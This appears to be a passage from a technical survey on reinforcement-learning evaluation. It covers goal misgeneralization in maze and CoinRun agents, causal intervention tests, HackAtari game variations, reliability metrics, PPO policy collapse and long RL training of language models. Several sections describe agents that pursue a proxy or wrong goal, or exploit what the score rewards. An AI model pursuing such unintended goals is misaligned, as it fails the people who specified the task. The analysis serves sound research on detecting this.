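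Going to yellow objects and going to diagonal lines earned the same reward in training, so the reward can't determine whether an agent that goes to yellow objects has learned the wrong goal. It has if the designer wanted it to find lines, but if the designer wanted it to find yellow things, it has generalised correctly.

Chance may determine which rule the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour in their experiments was consistent across several training seeds. But in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and found that the preference for colour or shape can change when only the seed changes. A developer who retrains an agent therefore has to repeat the variation test, even if the training score is the same.

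### Setting one variable at a time

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, turn such tests into a general method. They treat the agent as a black box, guess which features of the environment might drive its behaviour, and set one of those features themselves. In causal notation, $P(T \mid R)$ is the probability of an outcome $T$ among episodes in which a feature $R$ happens to have a certain value, and $P(T \mid do(R))$ is the probability of $T$ when the experimenter gives $R$ that value. These probabilities can differ greatly when another feature usually changes with $R$.

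The first example is a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at the end of the left or right arm. In the usual mazes, the floor is sand when the pill is on the left and grass when it is on the right. Agent A trained only in these mazes, while agent B trained with all four combinations of floor and pill position. Both agents found the pill in about 99% of episodes in the usual mazes, so watching them there doesn't reveal any difference.

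To find one, the researchers moved the pill independently of the floor. The probability that an agent goes left when they put the pill on the left is

$$P(T=\text{left} \mid do(R=\text{left})) = \sum_f P(T=\text{left} \mid F=f,\, R=\text{left})\, P(F=f)$$

Here $R$ is the position of the pill, $F$ is the type of floor, and $T$ is the arm the agent chooses. For an agent that always follows the floor, the first factor is 1 on one type of floor and 0 on the other. If both types are equally common, the sum is $1 \times 0.5 + 0 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. Agent A scored 0.54 with the pill on the left and 0.47 with it on the right, close to the 0.5 expected from this rule. Agent B scored 0.996 in both cases.

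When the researchers set the floor instead, agent A chose the same arm for each type of floor in about 99% of episodes, while agent B went each way about half the time. In the published results, agent A goes left on grass, although the training described should have taught it to go right. The labels are probably swapped in either the results or the training description, but this doesn't affect the conclusion that A follows the floor.

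Another example shows how an average can hide such a difference. Two agents have to pick up a reward in a square room. Agent A trained with rewards all over the room, and agent B only with rewards in the southern quarter. The original test also used southern rewards. Déletang and colleagues then moved the reward to each quarter in turn, with 1,000 rollouts per agent:

| Position of the reward | Success of agent A | Success of agent B |
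|---|---|---|
| Original test | 0.988 | 0.965 |
| South | 0.988 | 0.986 |
| West | 0.988 | 0.711 |
| East | 0.987 | 0.507 |
| North | 0.985 | 0.230 |

On the original test, the agents are 2.3 percentage points apart. With equal weight on the four quarters, A averages 0.987 and B only 0.609, a difference of 38 points. Even a test that covers the whole room could miss this if most of its rewards were in the south. With 96% of the rewards there and the rest spread evenly over the other three quarters, B's average would be

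$$0.96 \times 0.986 + 0.04 \times \frac{0.711 + 0.507 + 0.230}{3} \approx 0.966$$

This is almost exactly its score on the original test.

Déletang and colleagues note that B does worse the farther the reward is from the south. Distance can't explain why B succeeds 20 percentage points more often in the west than in the east, since both are equally far from the south. The gap is too large to be luck in the rollouts if each quarter had about 250 of them. The gap may be an accident of B's training, and an agent trained with another seed might be better in the east, but testing only one agent of each kind can't show whether this is so.

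Researchers can also intervene during an episode. In a memory test, the agent sees a tile of grass or sand at the start of a wide corridor, and the tile indicates which way to turn at the end. Déletang and colleagues tested one agent with an internal memory and one without. Both chose the correct side at least 97% of the time, so a high score did not show that an agent had internal memory. The agent without it succeeded by walking along the wall on the correct side, so its position preserved the information. When the researchers pushed it to the opposite wall, its success fell to 11% for one tile and 0.4% for the other. The agent with internal memory returned to the correct side after a push and still succeeded in over 99% of episodes.

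These examples are tiny, and the researchers trained some of the agents to have a known weakness. In practice, an analyst doesn't know which feature to change. Moving the pill shows that agent A isn't looking for it, but finding out that A follows the floor takes another guess and another test. Déletang and colleagues acknowledge that identifying the hidden factor can be much harder than discovering the failure.

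### Making games easier

An agent's score may drop after a change simply because the new task is harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) try to rule this out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* by making Atari games easier, or at least no harder. If people do at least as well as before but a trained agent fails, greater difficulty can't be the reason. The agent may have relied on a feature that the change removed.

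The HackAtari software offers more than 224 variations of over 33 games. The games' source code isn't public, so HackAtari changes values in the console's memory while a game is running. This can recolour an object, remove an enemy or hold a car in place, and it hardly slows the game down.

Pong shows how precise such a change can be. Two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles, and the computer controls the agent's opponent. The opponent moves up when the ball is above its paddle and down when the ball is below. Its position therefore gives away the ball's height, and earlier work by Delfosse and colleagues found that agents learn to use it. In the variation, HackAtari does the following at each step:

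1. Read the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed.
2. If the ball is moving towards the agent, overwrite the opponent's vertical position with its previous value.
3. Otherwise, leave the opponent alone.

In the modified version of Pong, the opponent stands still after each of its shots until the agent returns the ball. The ball moves as before, so an agent that watches it needs no new skill. A Pong score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, and a game ends when one side has 21. PPO's score fell from 18 to −15 and DQN's fell from 19 to −15. The score of IMPALA, a method that gathers experience from many copies of a game at once, fell only from 9 to 6.

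Pictures that highlight the parts of the screen an agent responds to would not have revealed this, because for PPO they mark the ball and both paddles.

Blüml and colleagues tested six algorithms that learn from the screen image, including DQN, PPO and IMPALA, and several that receive a description of the objects on the screen. They trained some agents themselves and took others from public collections. Most had played 200 million frames of the original games, with sticky actions. The main comparison covers 17 games. The paper's full list and a caption give 32 variations, though one passage gives 30. Each result comes from 30 episodes. All the algorithms did significantly worse on the variations overall.

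For the human comparison, the researchers chose 15 games with one variation each. They recruited people online and assigned each to one game. Participants practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes while being recorded, and then played the variation for 15 minutes. They received £7, plus up to £3 for good scores. According to the appendix, 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after the researchers removed incomplete sessions, sessions with technical problems and people who had stopped playing. The paper also gives a figure of 134 participants, without explaining it.

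These are some of the average scores before and after the change:

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
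| Space Invaders: shields move 3 pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Bank Heist: two extra police cars | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 | 269 → 242 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

Because the games use different scales, Blüml and colleagues calculate the relative change in how far a player is ahead of a random agent:

$$\text{change} = \frac{(M_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{new}}) - (M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}})}{|M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}}|}$$

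Here $M$ is the player's score and $R$ is the random agent's, each in the old and the new version of the game. A result of −100% means the player does no better than the random agent in the new version. In Pong the random agent scores about −20.6 in both versions, and the change is −85% for PPO, −10% for IMPALA and +55% for people.

By this measure, IMPALA lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games, and the other screen-based algorithms generally lost more. People improved in 13 of the games. Their average fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the extra police cars chase the player constantly, and by over a third in Ms. Pac-Man. Blüml and colleagues suggest that participants may have been tired or memorised a safe route through the old maze. If they had memorised a route, they too had relied on something that held only in the original game.

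The measure compares each player with its own earlier performance, so it can misrepresent skill. People improved by 55% in Pong, which amounts to three points. They scored about −15 in the original game, the same as PPO after its collapse. With the opponent standing still, PPO is about as good as a person with half an hour of practice, and IMPALA is far better than either.

The figure of 10 out of 15 also doesn't estimate how often agents fail when a game gets easier. The researchers picked these games because most agents did worse on the variations and because they expected people to do at least as well as before. On the other 17 variations in the list, IMPALA's raw score fell by more than half on only six.

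Small differences between variations can change which algorithm scores higher. In Freeway the player guides a chicken across a busy road. With all the cars stopped, as in the human study, IMPALA scored 35 and PPO 8. In a second HackAtari variation, which also stops all the cars but in different places, PPO scored 39 and IMPALA 11. A researcher who used only one of these variations could conclude that one algorithm copes with stationary traffic and the other doesn't, while a researcher who used the other variation could conclude the opposite.

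Describing the screen to an agent as a set of objects helps it cope with some changes. SCoBots, agents that use decision trees and receive properties such as each object's position, lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. New colours did not affect the object-based agents, but they still did badly after most gameplay changes, and Blüml and colleagues conclude that seeing objects is not enough.

The paper gives conflicting explanations for why IMPALA did better than the other algorithms. The results section credits differences in network design, while the closing discussion points to the way IMPALA learns. The paper also describes PPO's network in two incompatible ways, once as the standard one for Atari and once as similar to IMPALA's. A fair test would train both algorithms with the same network.

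### Other explanations for a drop

Blüml and colleagues conclude from these failures that the agents choose "the right actions for the wrong reasons". But other causes can also make an agent fail in an easier game.

An agent may not recognise what it sees after the environment changes. PPO's score in Breakout fell from 391 to 4 when the paddle and the ball turned red. PPO receives the screen in shades of grey, so only their brightness changed for the agent. The result shows that the agent depended on the usual brightness to find the paddle or the ball. It doesn't show that the agent was trying to do anything other than return the ball. When only the bricks turned red, PPO scored 413, slightly more than in the original game.

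Unfamiliar input could also contribute to the failure in Pong, since no agent had seen the opponent stand still while the ball approached. IMPALA's small drop shows that a trained network can handle this input. A further test could make the opponent move the wrong way. An agent that relies on the opponent should then put its paddle in a predictably wrong place, whereas the errors of an agent failing only because the input is unfamiliar should show no such pattern.

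The change may also remove the agent's source of points. In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who can score by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching her child. Agents tend to fight the monkeys instead of rescuing the child. With the monkeys gone, both PPO and IMPALA scored zero, although human players still scored thousands of points. Blüml and colleagues see this as a difference between the agents' goal and the human one, but the original game rewards fighting, and the agents learned to do what it rewards. The problem is at least partly that the score was used to measure whether agents rescue the child.

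The human comparison also has a weakness, because people could keep learning during their 15 minutes with each new version, while the agents' networks no longer changed. At least some players also knew what to expect, because the sample instruction page for Freeway mentions that all the cars have stopped. The experiment tests whether a finished policy works immediately, so it can't rule out that an agent that fails at first would recover with a little more training. This is the right test for an agent that will not learn after release, but it is harsher than the one people faced.

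Everyone also played the original before the variation, so practice alone could have raised the later scores. A control group that kept playing the original would have measured this effect. Practice could plausibly explain the three extra points in Pong, where the human average comes from only about eight people and has a wide confidence interval. It is a much less plausible explanation for River Raid, where the average rose from 2,407 to 13,223.

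To tell a wrong goal from mere failure, researchers need to look at what the agent does as well as its score. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal criterion. They ask whether a recorded path is more likely to come from an *agent* that pursues some goal or from a *device* that reacts to its surroundings by fixed rules:

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

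Here $\tau$ is the path, $R$ ranges over possible goals, $d$ ranges over possible sets of rules, and $\eta$ is the prior probability of each. Goal misgeneralization means the reward is low but the first probability is higher than the second.

They tried this on a grid of 20 by 20 cells, where every accessible cell is a possible goal. A device sees only what kind of cell lies directly ahead. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation:

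| Path | Agent | Device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders after a change of starting point | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The difference of 15.9 in the second row means that a goal is about eight million times likelier than fixed rules to explain the path. The criterion correctly separates this path from the wandering one. But the researchers generated these paths with a program rather than recording trained agents, and they note that the sums quickly become impossible to calculate in larger environments.

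The answer also depends on how difficult the environment is. In the corridor, the single rule "move right" explains everything the robot does, while a goal-based explanation would have to specify one of eleven cells, so the criterion would class the robot as a device. An agent in CoinRun also heads right, but it has to get past different obstacles in every level, so its behavior is much harder to explain with a few fixed reactions.

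This distinction suggests that the CoinRun and Pong failures differ in kind. The CoinRun agents competently went somewhere other than the coin, so they appear to have learned a different goal. The Pong agents had learned to return the ball and probably still tried to, but they judged its position from the opponent. Both relied on a shortcut, but only the CoinRun failure is good evidence of a wrong goal.

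Blüml and colleagues concede that researchers may learn little about more realistic tasks from Atari games, and that the size of a performance drop is hard to interpret without a common scale of difficulty. They also warn that agents may overfit to HackAtari's variations if the collection becomes popular. For example, a developer could train an agent on the version of Pong with the motionless opponent, and the agent might then pass that test while relying on some other regularity. They expect that an agent trained only on the original games has probably learned the intended task if it can handle enough variations, but they don't say how many are enough.

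## Stability during training and the choice of training budget

The agents in the modified mazes and Atari games had already finished training. Researchers choose when to stop training, and this choice can change the result because performance can differ sharply from one evaluation to the next. Tessler, Merlis and Mannor (2019) plotted individual runs of TD3, an improved version of DDPG, in *Stabilizing Deep Reinforcement Learning with Conservative Updates*. On a pendulum-balancing task, TD3 reached the maximum score of 1,000, but its policy could be nearly perfect at one evaluation and very bad at the next. Many papers plot a moving average instead, which makes the curves easier to read but hides such drops.

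### Dispersion and risk

Chan and colleagues measure reliability across time within a run, across runs, and across rollouts of a fixed policy. In each case they measure dispersion, the width of the distribution, and risk, the severity of its worst outcomes:

| | Dispersion | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Across time | Interquartile range of the changes between evaluations, within a sliding window | Short-term: CVaR of the changes. Long-term: CVaR of the drawdown |
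| Across runs | Interquartile range over runs, after smoothing each curve | CVaR of the runs' final performance |
| Across rollouts | Interquartile range over rollouts | CVaR over rollouts |

The interquartile range is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes, has this formula:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \mathbf{E}\left[X \mid X \le \text{VaR}_\alpha(X)\right]$$

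Here $\text{VaR}_\alpha(X)$ is the $\alpha$-quantile, the value below which a fraction $\alpha$ of the results fall. With 30 runs and $\alpha = 0.1$, the CVaR is the average of the three worst runs.

The drawdown compares performance at evaluation $T$ with the best earlier performance:

$$\text{Drawdown}_T = R_T - \max_{t<T} R_t$$

Chan and colleagues measure dispersion across time on the changes between evaluations, $y'_t = y_t - y_{t-1}$, because improvement would otherwise count as instability. A run that climbs steadily from 60 to 100 has widely spread scores, but its changes are all the same. Differencing removes the trend and has no settings to choose. They also argue that differencing suits training curves, which they describe as an accumulation of lasting shocks, like a random walk. Their evidence for this is mixed, since a standard statistical test rejected the random-walk hypothesis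 for 72% of the original Atari curves. This suggests that subtracting a fitted trend would have suited many of them.

They also normalise the results. For short-term risk, they divide each change by the time between evaluations, since losing 40 points in 1,000 steps is a faster decline than losing them in 10,000. They then divide the training metrics by the algorithm's range of performance, from its starting level to its 95th percentile, because variability tends to grow with performance. A swing of 50 points is 1% of the range for an algorithm that climbs from 0 to 5,000, but half the range for one that climbs from 0 to 100.

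### Two runs that lose 40 points

Suppose one run scores 100, 60 and 100 at successive evaluations, and another scores 100, 90, 80, 70 and 60. Before normalisation, the metrics describe them as follows:

| | Sudden drop | Slow decline |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | −40, +40 | −10, −10, −10, −10 |
| Largest single drop | −40 | −10 |
| Drawdowns | −40, 0 | −10, −20, −30, −40 |
| Deepest drawdown | −40 | −40 |
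| Interquartile range of the changes | 40 | 0 |

The sudden drop is four times as large as each step of the slow decline, but both runs reach the same drawdown. The slow decline has zero dispersion across time because its steps are all the same size. Low dispersion across time is therefore not evidence that an agent keeps what it has learned.

The fraction $\alpha$ also affects the comparison. Suppose training continues until each run has 100 changes and 100 drawdowns, with the first run, which recovered, staying at 100 and the second at 60. If risk is the average of the worst 5%, the long-term risk is −8 for the first run and −40 for the second. The short-term risk is −8 for both, because each lost 40 points within its five worst changes. With the worst 1%, the short-term risk is −40 for the first run and −10 for the second, while the long-term risks are equal. Chan and colleagues list settings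 that papers should report, such as the window size and the length of training, but they do not include $\alpha$.

Long-term risk also depends on how often researchers evaluate the agent. Someone who evaluated the first run only at its first and third points would see no drawdown. Chan and colleagues therefore compare this metric only between experiments with the same evaluation frequency.

### Performance and reliability can disagree

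Chan and colleagues trained five algorithms on simulated bodies, with 30 runs per task and two million steps per run. They report seven tasks but name only six. They evaluated the policies every 1,000 steps, then recorded 30 rollouts of each run's final policy. Soft actor-critic and TD3 had the best median performance, at about the same level. Soft actor-critic was more reliable than TD3 on every metric during training, but both did relatively poorly on the metrics for final policies.

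They also analysed existing runs of four algorithms from the DQN family on 60 Atari games. Rainbow had significantly better median performance than IQN, which learns to predict the whole distribution of returns. But IQN did better than Rainbow on many of the reliability metrics, although not always significantly.

Chan and colleagues tuned the algorithms on the simulated bodies for final performance, so different settings might have made some of them more reliable. The Atari data contained only five runs per game, so the worst fifth of the runs was a single run. The ranks, averaged across tasks, show which algorithm was more reliable but not by how much. Averaging can also hide differences between tasks. Soft actor-critic's runs varied no more than those of the other algorithms on most of the simulated bodies, but slightly more on HalfCheetah.

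### A policy that always fails is stable

A robot that always drives into the wall at the end without a dock scores zero in every evaluation, run and rollout. Its scores have no dispersion, drops or drawdown, so it gets the best possible result before normalisation on five of the seven metrics in Chan and colleagues' table. The other two, risk across runs and risk across rollouts, reveal the failure because they average levels of performance instead of measuring differences. Normalisation does not help, because it would mean dividing by the robot's range of performance, which is also zero.

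Reading stability beside performance answers this objection. Chan and colleagues treat reliability as a separate dimension and plot median performance next to their metrics. This works well for comparing two algorithms that perform about equally, such as soft actor-critic and TD3. The choice between a strong but erratic algorithm and a weaker but steadier one still depends on the use. A developer who trains in simulation can save the policy at every evaluation and keep the best, so instability mainly wastes computing time. A robot that learns while working among people may do harm during each bad period.

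Keeping the best saved policy can introduce the same bias as reporting the best run. Tessler and colleagues reduce this problem by testing the old policy again whenever they consider replacing it. TD3 normally keeps two copies of its policy, one that changes with every update and a *target* that slowly follows it. In their version the target stays fixed, and the algorithm does the following every 10,000 or 50,000 steps:

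1. Run both policies for ten episodes.
2. Use a t-test to check whether the newer policy has a higher average return.
3. Replace the target only if the newer policy is better with a confidence of 80–90%.

Tessler and colleagues trained each version five times per task for a million steps, including the steps used for these tests. Their conservative version had the best average performance late in training and the lowest dispersion across time. In the pendulum tasks, it rarely replaced an optimal policy with a worse one. A simpler version that compared average scores without retesting the old policy did about as well overall on short-term risk. Tessler and colleagues planned to measure risk by drawdown but instead reported drops between successive evaluations, which could miss a slow decline.

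Ordinary TD3 was ahead early in training, but the conservative version later overtook it. A comparison with a small training budget would therefore have favoured ordinary TD3.

### Rankings at small and large budgets

Learning curves often cross. Suppose a fast algorithm and a slow one have these expected scores after $t$ thousand steps:

$$\text{fast}(t) = 800\left(1 - e^{-t/50}\right) \qquad \text{slow}(t) = 1000\left(1 - e^{-t/200}\right)$$

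The table gives their scores at three budgets, along with their average scores since the start of training:

| Steps | Fast, current | Slow, current | Fast, average | Slow, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 692 | 393 | 454 | 213 |
| 500,000 | 800 | 918 | 720 | 633 |
| 1,000,000 | 800 | 993 | 760 | 801 |

The slow algorithm has the highest current score after about 320,000 steps, but it doesn't have the highest average score until about 780,000. A researcher who stops training at 500,000 steps would therefore rank it first by current score but not by average score.

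*Sample efficiency* is how little experience an algorithm needs to reach a given score, so it depends on the score chosen. The fast algorithm reaches 600 points after 69,000 steps, while the slow one needs 183,000. The slow algorithm reaches 900 points after 461,000 steps, and the fast one never does.

Atari researchers use very different training budgets. Atari 100k allows 100,000 decisions per game, or 400,000 frames, since an agent usually makes one decision every four frames. The older standard of 200 million frames is 500 times as long, about 39 days of play. The small budget is still in use. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) includes experiments on Atari 100k.

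The settings in that paper show how closely an algorithm can be tuned to its training budget. The agent starts with entirely random actions and reduces their share to 1% over 2,001 steps, which is 2% of its training. It learns from a store of its last 100,000 steps, which is large enough to hold the whole run. In a run of 200 million frames, or 50 million decisions, the same settings would complete the reduction in random actions within the first 0.004% of training, and the store would hold only the latest 0.2% of the agent's experience.

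*On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (2024) suggests that Rainbow's settings may be too closely tuned to 200 million frames, and DER's to Atari 100k. It tests how well settings transfer by training DER and DrQ(ε), both developed for Atari 100k, at that budget and at one 100 times as long (40 million frames). If the best settings differ between the two budgets, a comparison at one budget partly measures which algorithm was tuned for it.

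In *Self-Driving Car Racing* (2024), a small study of a driving game, PPO reached an average score of 800 within 400,000 steps, became steadier until 600,000, and then suddenly became unstable. A version with different optimiser settings reached 700 in under 100,000 steps, faster than the others, but soon collapsed. The modified version would have looked better than the original in a test at 100,000 steps, but probably worse in one at 500,000.

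Changing the budget can also change the algorithm. Researchers often reduce PPO's learning rate to zero by the planned end of training. Continuing a finished run then doesn't show what a longer run would have done, because the policy has stopped changing. MBPO also follows a schedule. On Humanoid, it lengthens the sequences it simulates in its learned model from 1 step to 25 between episode 20 and episode 300, the last one planned. A researcher who doubles the budget has to decide whether to stretch such a schedule or leave it unchanged.

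### Performance that falls for good

With enough training, some algorithms lose what they had learned and do not recover, which is called policy collapse. (Shahid uses the term differently in *The Agency Circuit*, for agents that stop acting after a series of bad outcomes.) Dohare and colleagues showed in 2023 that PPO can collapse when training runs longer than usual.

*Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (Elsayed, Lan and colleagues, 2024) reports the same gradual decline on several simulated bodies, with PPO's default settings and 30 runs per task. Its graph leaves out the tasks without a collapse, so it does not show how common the problem is.

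In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) trained PPO on six Atari games and four simulated bodies, with five seeds per setting and a constant learning rate. Performance collapsed in three of the six games and on three of the four bodies. PPO collects a batch of experience and then makes several passes over it to update the policy. More passes made performance collapse earlier, but it also collapsed with fewer passes when training was long enough.

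Model-based algorithms can also become unstable. In *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024) compared MBPO with their own algorithm, MACURA, which stops simulating when its learned model becomes too uncertain. MACURA learned faster in most tasks. Their main comparison on HalfCheetah ended after 400,000 steps, but when they extended training to a million, both algorithms became unstable. The researchers suspect that either the model or the network that predicts future rewards overfits after training repeatedly on similar data.

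### How PPO loses its distinctions between states

Moalla and colleagues examined the last hidden layer of the policy network to look for the cause of PPO's collapse. This layer's outputs are the network's internal description of a state, and the final layer uses them to calculate the probability of each action. If different states produce nearly the same outputs, the agent cannot respond to them differently.

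They measure the variety of these outputs by their *feature rank*. They collect the outputs for many states in a matrix $\Phi$, with one row per state, and calculate its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_D$. These show how much the outputs vary along each of $D$ independent directions. The rank is the smallest number of directions that accounts for over 99% of the total:

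$$\min\left\{k : \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sigma_j^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{D}\sigma_j^2} > 0.99\right\}$$

If the squared singular values are 90, 9.5 and 0.5, the first two make up 99.5% of the total and the rank is 2.

The rank fell in five of the six Atari games and in seven of eight experiments on the simulated bodies, which tested each body with two types of network. Around the time of a collapse, most units in the layer became inactive, meaning they gave the same output for every state. The agent then chose among its actions with nearly equal probabilities, whatever it saw.

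PPO has a safeguard that should prevent such drastic changes. Let $r$ be the new probability of an action divided by its probability under the policy that collected the batch, and let $\Psi$ be the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action was than expected. For each action, PPO maximises

$$\min\left(r\Psi,\; \text{clip}(r,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\Psi\right)$$

The clip function limits $r$ to between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. Once a good action's probability in a given state has risen by the fraction $\epsilon$, raising it further does not improve the training objective.

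Moalla and colleagues use a small model to show why the safeguard fails when the rank is low. Suppose the layer has only one active unit, which outputs 1 in state $x$ and 2 in state $y$. There are two actions, each with a probability of 0.5 in both states, and the first action is good in both. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, its probability should not exceed 0.6 in either state. The probability depends on one adjustable number $d$:

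$$\pi(a_1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}} \qquad \pi(a_1 \mid y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2d}}$$

As $d$ increases, the probability of the good action reaches 0.6 first in state $y$, and the updates from $y$ stop. The updates from state $x$ continue until the probability there is also 0.6, at $d = 0.405$. By then the probability in $y$ is 0.69, well above the limit. If the unit's output in $y$ were −1 instead, the same updates from $x$ would lower the probability of the good action in $y$ to 0.4.

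In a healthy network, updates for different states interfere less with each other. As the rank falls, they interfere more and the safeguard weakens, which allows larger changes that can damage the representation further. The model shows only that this can happen, but in trained agents, Moalla and colleagues also observed the largest violations of the limit around the time of the collapse.

To find out why the agents did not recover, they then gave saved copies of the networks a fixed amount of training to imitate a randomly initialised network. Copies saved later in PPO training did worse, with a steep deterioration around the collapse. This loss of the ability to learn is known as *loss of plasticity*. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reported it in agents that cycle through a series of Atari games, but Moalla and colleagues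 observed it while the task stayed the same. Even then, the agent's experience changes, because a better policy takes it to different states.

### Remedies and their results

Moalla and colleagues extend PPO's safeguard to the internal description. Their method, *Proximal Feature Optimization*, adds a penalty for changes in the last hidden layer:

$$L = \mathbf{E}\left[\sum_t \left\lVert \phi_\theta(S_t) - \phi_{\text{old}}(S_t) \right\rVert^2\right]$$

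Here $\phi_\theta(S_t)$ contains the inputs to the layer's activation functions in state $S_t$, and $\phi_{\text{old}}$ contains the inputs under the policy that collected the batch. The penalty uses these inputs because an inactive unit's output often provides no gradient that could reactivate the unit. With the penalty, the rank stayed higher and fewer units became inactive. Ordinary PPO had collapsed in the Atari games Phoenix and NameThisGame, but PPO with the penalty did not.

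They also tried sharing hidden layers between the policy and the critic, which predicts future rewards. This helped in the same two games but ruined performance in Gravitar, where rewards are rare. To check whether rare rewards were the reason, they hid 90% of the rewards in Phoenix, and sharing the layers became harmful there as well.

Other remedies change Adam, the standard method for calculating the size of each update. Adam divides a running average of recent gradients, $m$, by the square root of a running average of their squares, $v$. With the default settings, $m$ reflects roughly the last 10 updates and $v$ the last 1,000. Suppose the gradients have been close to zero for a long time and then jump to 1. After ten more updates,

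$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}} = \frac{1-0.9^{10}}{\sqrt{1-0.999^{10}}} \approx 6.5$$

The update is 6.5 times its normal size because $v$ has barely reacted. Dohare and colleagues recommended shortening the memory of $v$ to match that of $m$. Both are then averages with the same weights, so $m^2$ cannot exceed $v$ and the ratio $|m|/\sqrt{v}$ cannot exceed 1.

Experimental support for this argument is weak. When Moalla and colleagues matched the two memories, the rank increased in the Atari games, but not enough to prevent collapse. The modified PPO that collapsed quickly in the driving game also used matched memories, of about 100 updates each. *Adam on Local Time* (2024) found that matched memories did not improve on ordinary Adam in 57 Atari games or in Craftax, a survival game. In the same paper, restarting Adam's step counter for each new batch while keeping the averages worked better, raising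 the 75th percentile of the Atari scores from 220% to 338% of human performance. These scores come from a fixed training budget, so they do not show whether the method prevents a later collapse.

Elsayed and colleagues limit the size of the network's weights. If a layer's initial weights lie between $-s$ and $s$, they clip its weights to between $-\kappa s$ and $\kappa s$ after every update. For a layer with 64 inputs, $s = 1/\sqrt{64} = 0.125$, so setting $\kappa = 2$ keeps every weight between $-0.25$ and $0.25$. With clipping, PPO kept improving on the tasks where it had previously declined. Clipping also greatly improved DQN and Rainbow at ten times the usual number of updates per step, although Elsayed and colleagues tested this for only 10 million frames with five seeds. They chose each method's settings by its performance on the same tasks, which may have inflated the results.

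Another approach is to replace inactive units. In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that the number of inactive units grows during training and proposed recycling them. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) combines PPO with a related method that resets some of the weights each time it replaces a unit.

### Prolonged training of language models

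Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve language models at tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA studied long training of this kind. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 136,000 problems, using roughly 16,000 GPU hours.

Their algorithm, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to each problem and compares their rewards. The advantage of an answer is

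$$A = \frac{R - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_n)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_n)}$$

If 12 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If all 16 earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Long training can stall when the model's answers become too similar. Researchers call this loss of variety *entropy collapse*, because entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the options. Moalla and colleagues observed the opposite in PPO, where the collapsed policy had high entropy and chose almost at random. A monitor that raises an alarm only when entropy falls would miss the collapse in PPO.

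Liu and colleagues divided training into eight stages and intervened when problems appeared. Towards the end of the first stage, performance on validation problems became unstable. When they continued without intervening, the score on programming problems from the Codeforces website dropped sharply. They avoided this with a *hard reset*. A small penalty keeps the model close to an earlier copy of itself, and the reset replaces that copy with a recent version and clears the optimiser's running averages. With otherwise unchanged settings, the validation scores started to improve again.

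In the third stage, the answers suddenly became longer because the model repeated itself and failed to stop. Liu and colleagues then added a penalty for answers that did not end properly.

The better sampling temperature depended on the length of training. At a temperature of 1.2, the model initially earned lower rewards than at 0.6, but it improved steadily and overtook the 0.6 version. The lower temperature led to early instability and worse results on competition mathematics. Raising the temperature delayed entropy collapse but did not prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the earlier copy of the model worked better, as did a higher upper limit in the clip function. With a limit of 1.4 instead of 1.2, an update can raise the probability of a rare word from 1% to 1.4% before clipping takes effect.

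After all eight stages, the model scored 14.7 percentage points higher in mathematics and 54.8 points higher on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from learning the required answer format, which the original model had gotten wrong even on easy problems. The validation problems that guided the interventions included parts of the final test sets, so the final scores may be somewhat too high. The experiment shows that a drop during training need not be permanent, but one sequence of interventions is not enough to establish how reliably a reset works.

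Researchers disagree about whether such training teaches a model new solutions or only makes it choose familiar ones more often. Some found that a trained model does better with one attempt per problem, while the original model solves more problems when both have many attempts. Others found that models learned new solutions after longer training. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that both effects can occur, at different stages of training.

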